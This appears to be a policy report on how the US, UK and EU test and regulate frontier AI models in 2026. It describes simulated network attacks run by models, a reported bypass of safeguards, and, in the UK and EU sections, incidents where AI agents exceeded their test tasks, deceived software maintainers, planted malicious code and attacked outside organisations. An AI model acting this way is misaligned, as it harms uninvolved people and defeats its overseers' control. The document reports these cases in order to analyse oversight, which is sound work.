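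OpenAI complied but objected. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company argued against making the process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Most of what is known about who asked for the delay, and why, comes from anonymous sources. One source told Axios, for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, made the request because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos. Lutnick reportedly spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved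 the model.

The accounts also differ on who chose the first customers. OpenAI's public statement said only that it had shared information about its partners. But Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Altman's public comments support what he told staff. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

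OpenAI had tested the model heavily itself. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) of testing, in addition to outside evaluations. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 stayed below its highest-risk threshold for cyber capabilities. The testing centre then ran further tests, according to the unnamed source behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. So the centre's work seems to have mattered more here than in Anthropic's case, though no published result shows what it found.

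Axios' source said the government had approved the wide release. A White House official, also unnamed, disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, since the June order didn't require OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two products because of a letter. In July Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. Companies that hear this from him may not feel very free to refuse that path.

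### Who sets the threshold

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. No outsider would be able to catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will go unreviewed, and if it is too low, the government will delay harmless ones.

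The text is a little less clear than the objection implies. It has the director determine the threshold, but says only that developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. The Federation's reading is probably right in practice, since the NSA has the central role in the benchmark.

The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These research organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for government sponsors under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

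This would remove the dependence on the companies but not on the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and it sponsors several of the candidates. A laboratory that relies on the Pentagon for its budget might hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's threshold was wrong. The proposal should still catch honest mistakes, because a second group of specialists would see the evidence. Assessors could raise more awkward findings if they were allowed to report disagreements directly to the intelligence committees in Congress.

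### What the government could publish

Publishing the benchmark carries other risks besides helping attackers. Developers could train their models on the questions, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. A foreign intelligence service might also use detailed results to identify the model most worth stealing.

These reasons apply mainly to the test questions, the methods and the exact cut-off. The government could publish the number of models it reviewed, how long each review took, the broad types of skill it tested and how often outside assessors disagreed with the NSA. It could also publish the scores of older models that anyone can already use. It would be hard to turn any of this into an attack. The testing centre did something similar with DeepSeek, publishing scores from private tests without releasing the questions.

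Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks is another example. It would rate each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Publishing these criteria would not reveal any jailbreaks. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a scale like this by June, they could at least have used the same criteria when they argued about Amazon's report.

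Whether to name the trusted partners is a harder question, because attackers could use a list of organizations with access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the criteria for joining the list, which the Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish. Without them, a company that the government leaves out can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right connections.

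### The government as customer, litigant and opponent

Federal agencies also want to use the models that the government tests. In April, OpenAI was vetting government offices that applied for GPT-5.4-Cyber in the same way as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Two months later, officials were apparently deciding which customers could have OpenAI's next model. Reddie reports that government agencies were also among the first to regain access to Mythos. An agency has a reason to clear a model quickly if it wants the model for its own defences, but a reason to keep the release narrow if it wants an advantage over everybody else.

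The government also has to defend the restrictions in the lawsuit over the June letter, and its testing centre was part of the department that issued them. A published finding that Fable's original safeguards were strong would help the customer that sued, which gives the department a reason to withhold it. There is no evidence that it did so for that reason, but an independent tester would not have this conflict of interest.

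The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad. In late June, Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, described the company as embroiled in a legal and regulatory battle with the government. Transformer had attributed the April removal of the testing centre's director partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. People could reasonably wonder whether the June restrictions were aimed at the model or at the company.

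OpenAI got a request and a limited launch, while Anthropic got a legal order and had to shut down its service, even though their models reportedly had similar abilities. This difference makes a rather weak case that the government retaliated against Anthropic, because Anthropic had already released its models and the government had a report of a specific bypass. OpenAI had not yet launched, so a request was enough. But the government has no published standard with which to refute the accusation. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

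### The American AI Security Act

The bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would replace these requests and letters with a legal duty. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to submit each covered model to the NSA before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would test for abilities that could assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a broader review than the one in the June order. Dividing the rule-writing and testing between Commerce and the NSA would partly meet the Federation's objection.

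If the NSA missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the company could release the model anyway. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But safety would then depend on the NSA's speed, and the models that most need a careful review are likely to take the longest. A developer could also answer questions slowly until the time ran out. Starting the review period only when the developer has handed over everything the agency needs would remove the incentive to delay.

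Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace a government review. He is right that clearances matter, because testers who can't see intelligence about foreign hackers will find it harder to judge what would help those hackers. But the government decides who gets a clearance, and the research centres that the Federation recommends already do sensitive work. His claim about capacity is more doubtful, because Amazon's researchers reported a bypass of Fable's safeguards after government testers had spent weeks testing them, even if Anthropic is right that the bypass was minor.

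The government could also choose a reviewer other than the NSA. In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the Commerce Department's testing centre lead mandatory reviews, the Miami Herald reported. Companies would have to pass these reviews to be eligible for government contracts. A civilian centre could publish its results more easily than the NSA, if the White House allowed it.

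Sacks and others object that reviews slow deployment. OpenAI makes a more specific version of this argument about cyber defenders, who need good tools before attackers get them. Anthropic argued that applying the June standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, but it still wants the government to have the legal power to block unsafe models, under a transparent process based on technical facts.

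A 60-day review would delay American models, but the harm would be limited. The testing centre estimated in May that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind the American frontier. If every American model waited the full 60 days, users would get each one two months late, about a quarter of that lead. The delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next, because a developer can train its next model while the NSA examines the current one.

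The objection is stronger for updates. If Commerce counted every modest improvement as a "substantial modification", a company that updates its model once a month could have a version under review almost all the time. Much of the bill's burden would therefore depend on a definition the department has not yet written.

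## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by consent

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as the American testing centre, with a larger budget but no more legal power. The UK government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its budget is about £60 million ($80 million) a year, based on figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly two years of spending at the current rate.

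The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, noted in September that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). British regulators can't test an AI system before its release or stop a company from releasing it.

### How the institute gets its models

The institute can test models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Developers give it more access than ordinary customers get, for instance by letting it switch off the classifiers that block hacking requests.

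As long as the developer sets the release date, it also decides how long testing before release can last. The testers may get only a few days, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The institute publishes scores for named models on its website and compares rival companies' models on the same tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. Developers describe some of the institute's findings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model, but they choose which vulnerabilities to mention.

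Events in September 2026 showed how easily the institute could lose this access. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. Politico's two sources were anonymous, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats the block as an established fact, but British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The institute did acknowledge in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

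On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had kept its access after several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show whether the institute could test their newest models. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

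### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates what it can do with access. Anthropic presented the model as unusually capable at hacking, a claim that a developer might exaggerate. *That Mythos moment*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023 and could therefore compare this one with earlier ones on equal terms.

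The simplest of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. On each attempt, a model could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes.

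Mythos Preview made ten attempts and completed the whole attack in three of them, which no earlier model had done even once. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete attempts account for most of that lead. The other seven must have averaged about

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 18 steps

so when Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average.

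Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (a 95% confidence interval). A newer version of Mythos Preview, which the AI Security Institute tested later, succeeded in six of ten attempts. That increase alone could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. It probably was more capable, because no model had completed that network before.

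From the April result, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders and few of the security tools that a real company might use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

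The tests may also understate what the model can do. Its performance was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing could probably get further. The first version's failure on Cooling Tower, a network that simulates industrial equipment, revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment, because the model got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems.

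An outsider can read the institute's separate paper on the design of the network and check whether the conclusions follow from the scores. To check the scores, they would need the simulated network and the same version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic controlled access to the model. The institute's post also leaves out how long the testers had and whether Anthropic saw the text before publication. The public therefore has to trust the institute about the result, but no longer has to rely on Anthropic alone.

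### A tester inside the Cabinet Office

Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham abolished it on his first day as prime minister, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government.

The move kept testing and promotion in the same department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, that department also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, and it hosts a new taskforce meant to promote growth through AI. Narayan is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, which share control of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI firms. Raconteur names Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that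 came out of Google DeepMind, as one of those firms. The minister who announces the institute's tests of Google's models therefore works in two departments that also invest in a company with ties to Google.

The government is also a customer for AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier models helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers want to expand this work. A highly critical report on a model would be awkward for officials who were about to install it, but they also have more reason than most people to want to know its defects.

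One advantage of being close to the prime minister is that he may read what the testers write. On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the risks of AI systems that build their successors. They believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter in Parliament the next day.

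The letter was unlikely to please AI companies or attract investment. But it is weaker evidence of independence from Burnham, who was already calling for an international agreement on AI and could use the letter to support his case. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked the institute to publish it, which he might not have done if he disliked it. We would learn more about the institute's independence if it published a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in a model that the civil service was already using.

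Staffing creates another tie to the industry. The institute's supporters value its ability to recruit people who understand frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays them less than private companies do. People who accept lower pay may well care about safety, but the pay gap also gives them a reason to leave for a developer later, and to avoid antagonizing developers in the meantime. How much this matters depends partly on whether testers can keep shares in AI companies and whether they test a former employer's models.

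The institute could also lose expertise through reorganisation. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned after the July changes that civil servants leave when governments restructure departments at random. A tester that depends on a few dozen specialists could remain formally independent but lose the expertise it needs to find problems.

### The tests of 25 to 28 July 2026

In late July, the institute's staff ran seven models through 122 attempts to compare a new simulated network with an older one. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. In ten attempts, AI agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations.

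The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one attempt. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteers who maintain it. One of the volunteers spotted the code and rejected it. The agents also left material on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to contact other people. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

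These figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 attempts, or about one in five. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate of misbehaviour. The attempts were not independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left online. In some attempts, the institute had also set up the task wrongly, and the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond its instructions. But agents sometimes went beyond their instructions even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

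The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the attempts within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, and general network monitoring detected it only after the fact. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download the tools they needed. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed safety training made such an instruction unnecessary.

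The institute disclosed the incident fairly quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed the published report on 5 August, about a week after the discovery. Before publishing, the institute told GitHub what had happened, helped remove what the agents had left there and contacted others affected. It also released a technical report, which Out-Law, a legal news service, describes as 35 pages long.

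Out-Law also mentions that some commentators suspect incidents like this were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That seems unlikely here, because the institute had no model to sell and admitted to several mistakes of its own. But its budget depends on concern about AI, so it gains something when people take the danger more seriously, and an outside review would be useful.

The institute planned to ask METR, the non-profit that had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, for such a review. When it disclosed the incident, the two were still discussing what the review should cover. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

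Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already working with the institute on its own investigation, would have to give METR some of that access. The two developers have an interest in blaming the test, while the institute would rather the fault lay with the models. METR has no similar stake, though it also relies on developers for model access in its other work. The institute chose its reviewer and was negotiating the scope of the review, which put it in roughly the position of a developer that hires its own auditor.

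### Whether Parliament should give testers legal powers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September, the same month as the reported American request. The committee wants a new AI Bill and a single independent oversight body. The new body would set codes of practice, require transparency from companies and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that it could also test systems before they reach the market and withdraw dangerous ones.

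The committee's main argument is that British law mostly applies once somebody puts an AI system to use, so responsibility falls on a hospital or an employer, for example, when the fault may lie with the developer. By the time a regulator can act, a dangerous model may already be on sale. The institute can find the danger earlier, but it can do nothing if the developer refuses the test or ignores the finding.

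At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and some of them doubt that new powers are the most urgent need. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that several told the committee in February that statutory powers alone would not be enough and that they needed more funding and closer cooperation. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes that the data protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". These objections matter less for frontier testing, because the institute is already well funded and existing privacy law does not let it examine a model that a developer does not want to share.

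Ludlam and colleagues worry that a single body would lack the specialist knowledge to oversee AI in fields as different as healthcare and law. This is a good reason to leave the use of AI in hospitals to health regulators, but a weaker reason to leave nobody in charge of testing a general-purpose model before those fields start using it.

A more direct objection is that compulsion could reduce the cooperation the institute relies on. Developers currently switch off safeguards for its testers, and the institute says it talks to companies every day. A company with a legal duty might supply only what the law listed and route every other question through its lawyers. Engineers who now mention strange results informally might stop if that could lead to a fine.

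How far this would happen depends on why companies cooperate now. They get skilled testing from the institute, and they can cite a government body when they claim a model is safe. They would keep both benefits if the law changed. Parliament could also keep the voluntary agreements and add a power to demand access only if a company refuses. Companies would then have a reason to stay on good terms with the institute, and the institute would no longer have to accept whatever terms they offered.

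Geography is probably the bigger obstacle. The companies that the White House reportedly approached are American, and a British law could not release them from an order like the one that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June. Britain could forbid a company to sell a model in the UK until the institute had tested it, but this would put little pressure on Anthropic over a model like Mythos 5.1, which it was not offering outside the United States. A ban would matter more for models that companies want to sell widely, though Britain is a smaller market than the European Union, which already has its own legal powers.

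The government has moved only partway towards the committee's position. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and ministers began considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. A reporting duty could help the institute learn about failures that companies now keep private, but it would not by itself let the institute test a model before release.

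The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* complains that the deadline passed without any commitments. On 30 November Burnham told Parliament that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models, though they could decline it.

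## The European Union's AI Office: a legal right to inspect

The European Union has a legal right to inspect AI models, which Britain's testers lack. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on providers of the most capable ones, termed "models with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand a company's documents and examine its models, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

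### From documents to fines

The Office would normally begin by requesting documents. The European Commission's online text of *Article 91* lets it ask for the technical documentation that the Act already requires providers to keep, plus anything else needed to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole enforcement system. Unlike the attestation that OpenAI once gave METR, an answer to the AI Office can lead to a fine if it is false, though the Office first has to discover that it is false.

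The next step is an evaluation, in which the Office examines the model itself. *Article 92* allows this if the documents were not enough to establish whether the provider complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The second ground doesn't depend on the documents being insufficient, so in an emergency the Office could go straight to an evaluation. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. It may also discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company beforehand.

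Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to it, or by other means, including source code. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, also allows access to the model's weights (its parameters), the servers it runs on, and tools for inspecting and changing its internal state while it answers. Evaluators may get every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection that is too slow to use.

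The Commission may require the company to switch off any logs that record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could read them to learn the test questions and work out what the Office suspected.

On paper, this access is deeper than any described in NIST's announcement of the American testing agreements, but the Office can't take it by force. A frontier model is usually stored on its developer's servers, often outside Europe, and neither article mentions searching a company's premises or compelling its staff to give interviews. The Office would also learn little from evaluating one model about another that the company had never disclosed.

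*Article 93* covers what happens after the Office finds a problem. The Commission can ask the provider to meet its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so documents alone are not enough. The provider can instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined.

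The Commission can also act faster under the implementing regulation, by ordering interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs prima facie evidence that the provider has broken the Act, so it could not order them against a dangerous model whose maker had followed every rule. The US Commerce Department faced no such condition when it restricted Mythos and Fable in June.

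Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, so the limit lags behind a fast-growing company. If its turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is 1% of its current annual turnover.

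### How a company can contest the Office's decisions

Before fining a company, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can then see the documents behind the findings, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts it hires can usually read the full versions, provided they don't pass them on. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

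A company has fewer options at the evaluation stage. It can ask for more time and can object to the outside experts the Commission has chosen. The implementing regulation sets out no separate appeal against the decision to evaluate.

Most of these safeguards protect companies from an Office that is too strict. Someone who thinks it is too lenient has much less recourse. A company that builds products on another company's model can complain, and if its complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission must let it comment before closing them. The implementing regulation gives ordinary users no similar right.

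### The scientific panel

If the Office is lenient, the main outside check on it is a panel of 60 experts. The European Commission appoints them for renewable 24-month terms, with no more than three from any one country. Most are academics, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

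The Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests, so outsiders can at least look for conflicts. But a member who wants a second term has a slight reason not to embarrass the Commission.

Experts who carry out an evaluation face more detailed rules. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider their earlier evaluations for the Commission, presumably because a regular contractor may come to depend on the regulator.

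The Commission must weigh these ties, but they do not automatically disqualify anyone. This is probably sensible, because few people are qualified to do the job. Apollo Research, for example, might have to explain its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it could test models for the Office, but a strict ban would exclude it.

Providers can't easily remove an expert they dislike. The Commission can end an expert's appointment because of a provider's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

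The panel's strongest power is to send the Office a qualified alert. *Article 90* allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of members must agree, which means 31 of the 60. The panel covers subjects from cyber offence to the measurement of computing power, so a few specialists who spot a danger would have to persuade many colleagues in other fields.

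After an alert, the Commission may use its powers but doesn't have to. Article 90 does not require it to publish the alert or explain a decision to do nothing. If it had to give public reasons, ignoring a majority of its own experts would be much harder.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

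### Outside evaluators and the Code of Practice

The Office also relies on tests that the companies arrange. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A voluntary code of practice adds some details, such as a suggested minimum time for most evaluations.

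OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signing can affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting one.

Even so, Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers still partly define what counts as safe, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena thinks better access alone won't reveal these choices, because companies don't have to disclose them as choices, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating what they should be.

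This would help outsiders compare two companies that both claim to have tested a model thoroughly. Suppose one stopped when its testers ran out of ideas and the other stopped on its planned release date. Both could report that they had found no serious problem, but the first result would be much more reassuring. The Office could probably already use Article 91 to ask a company why it stopped testing, but the public wouldn't necessarily see the answer.

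### What the Office did with its powers in 2026

The Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

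The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The requests were probably binding, although Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it sends a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple and binding requests. The provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. All the companies replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

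The Office was still analysing the replies in early November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and attacked other organisations. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, how they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

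Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. This limits what document requests can achieve, because a company can't hand over a record of something it never noticed.

By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In late November, Uuk described an open letter in which several civil society groups urged the Commission to move from requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. The groups also complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and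 asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

That second request is probably more urgent. The Commission would need evidence to defend a large fine in court, and it will struggle to get enough from the companies' own replies. It also has little time. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so if the Commission spends longer than that on the first round of answers, it may end up judging a model that the developer has already replaced.

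### Models that escape during testing

The summer's incidents also raised doubts about whether the Act applied at all, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as a test of the law. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover a model still being tested. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

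An agent that attacks a real company is no longer confined to the laboratory in any ordinary sense, and its victims suffer the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. But the exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, and a company doesn't do that when its model escapes. The lawyers' objection would be much weaker if the model was already available in Europe when it escaped. Punto Informatico expects that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal fights with the companies.

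If the companies won, the Office would have deep access to models on the market but very little power over those still in development. Even on the Commission's reading, the Act would apply to a model still being tested only after something had gone wrong. The British institute can sometimes test earlier because it relies on agreements with developers instead of market law. Neither arrangement helped much with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering outside the United States.

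### A regulator that also promotes the industry

The AI Office is supposed to help European AI companies as well as police the market. It has invited European providers to present their products to a network of innovation hubs, according to the Commission's page about the scientific panel. Uuk reports that the Office briefed an advisory forum on both its enforcement and its innovation work at one meeting in November. Virkkunen's portfolio combines security with technological sovereignty, which broadly means depending less on foreign technology.

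Many of the leading developers are American, so an industrial policy that favoured European companies could make the Office too hard on OpenAI and too easy on a European rival. Trade and foreign policy could have the opposite effect. The Commission wants a global agreement on AI but has so far failed to persuade Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That could make it hesitate to fine an American company. These pressures could partly cancel out, but a company's treatment would then depend on relations with Washington as well as on the safety of its models.

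There is little evidence of bias in either direction so far. The known recipients of the safety questions are American, and the Commission has said that Chinese firms also received requests. Without a full list, outsiders can't check whether European developers had to answer the same questions.

### Whether a separate agency would be better

The EU could move enforcement to an agency with its own budget and no duty to promote European AI. If the agency's head had a fixed term, a commissioner who wanted to avoid a dispute during trade talks could not simply tell the agency to wait. It would also be easier to hold somebody responsible if the agency did nothing.

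The main argument against this is delay. The Act gives its powers to the Commission, so the EU would have to amend the law, and the new agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else. Stigler's argument about regulation also gives some reason for caution. Officials who deal only with AI companies might be easier for those companies to capture than a Commission that also has to listen to publishers, hospitals and industries that buy AI.

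For now, smaller changes seem better than creating a separate agency. The Commission could move the promotion of European AI out of the AI Office, publish the names of the companies it questions and respond publicly to the panel's alerts. These steps wouldn't stop a commissioner from pressuring the Office in private. If there were good evidence of that, the case for a separate agency would be much stronger.

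### Notified bodies and the PIP scandal

For certain high-risk products, the EU leaves checks to a notified body, a private certifier that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts have been postponed until 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

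A strict notified body may lose clients to a more lenient one. Notified bodies can also miss deliberate fraud, as one did in the scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP. The EU responded by tightening its supervision of these bodies.

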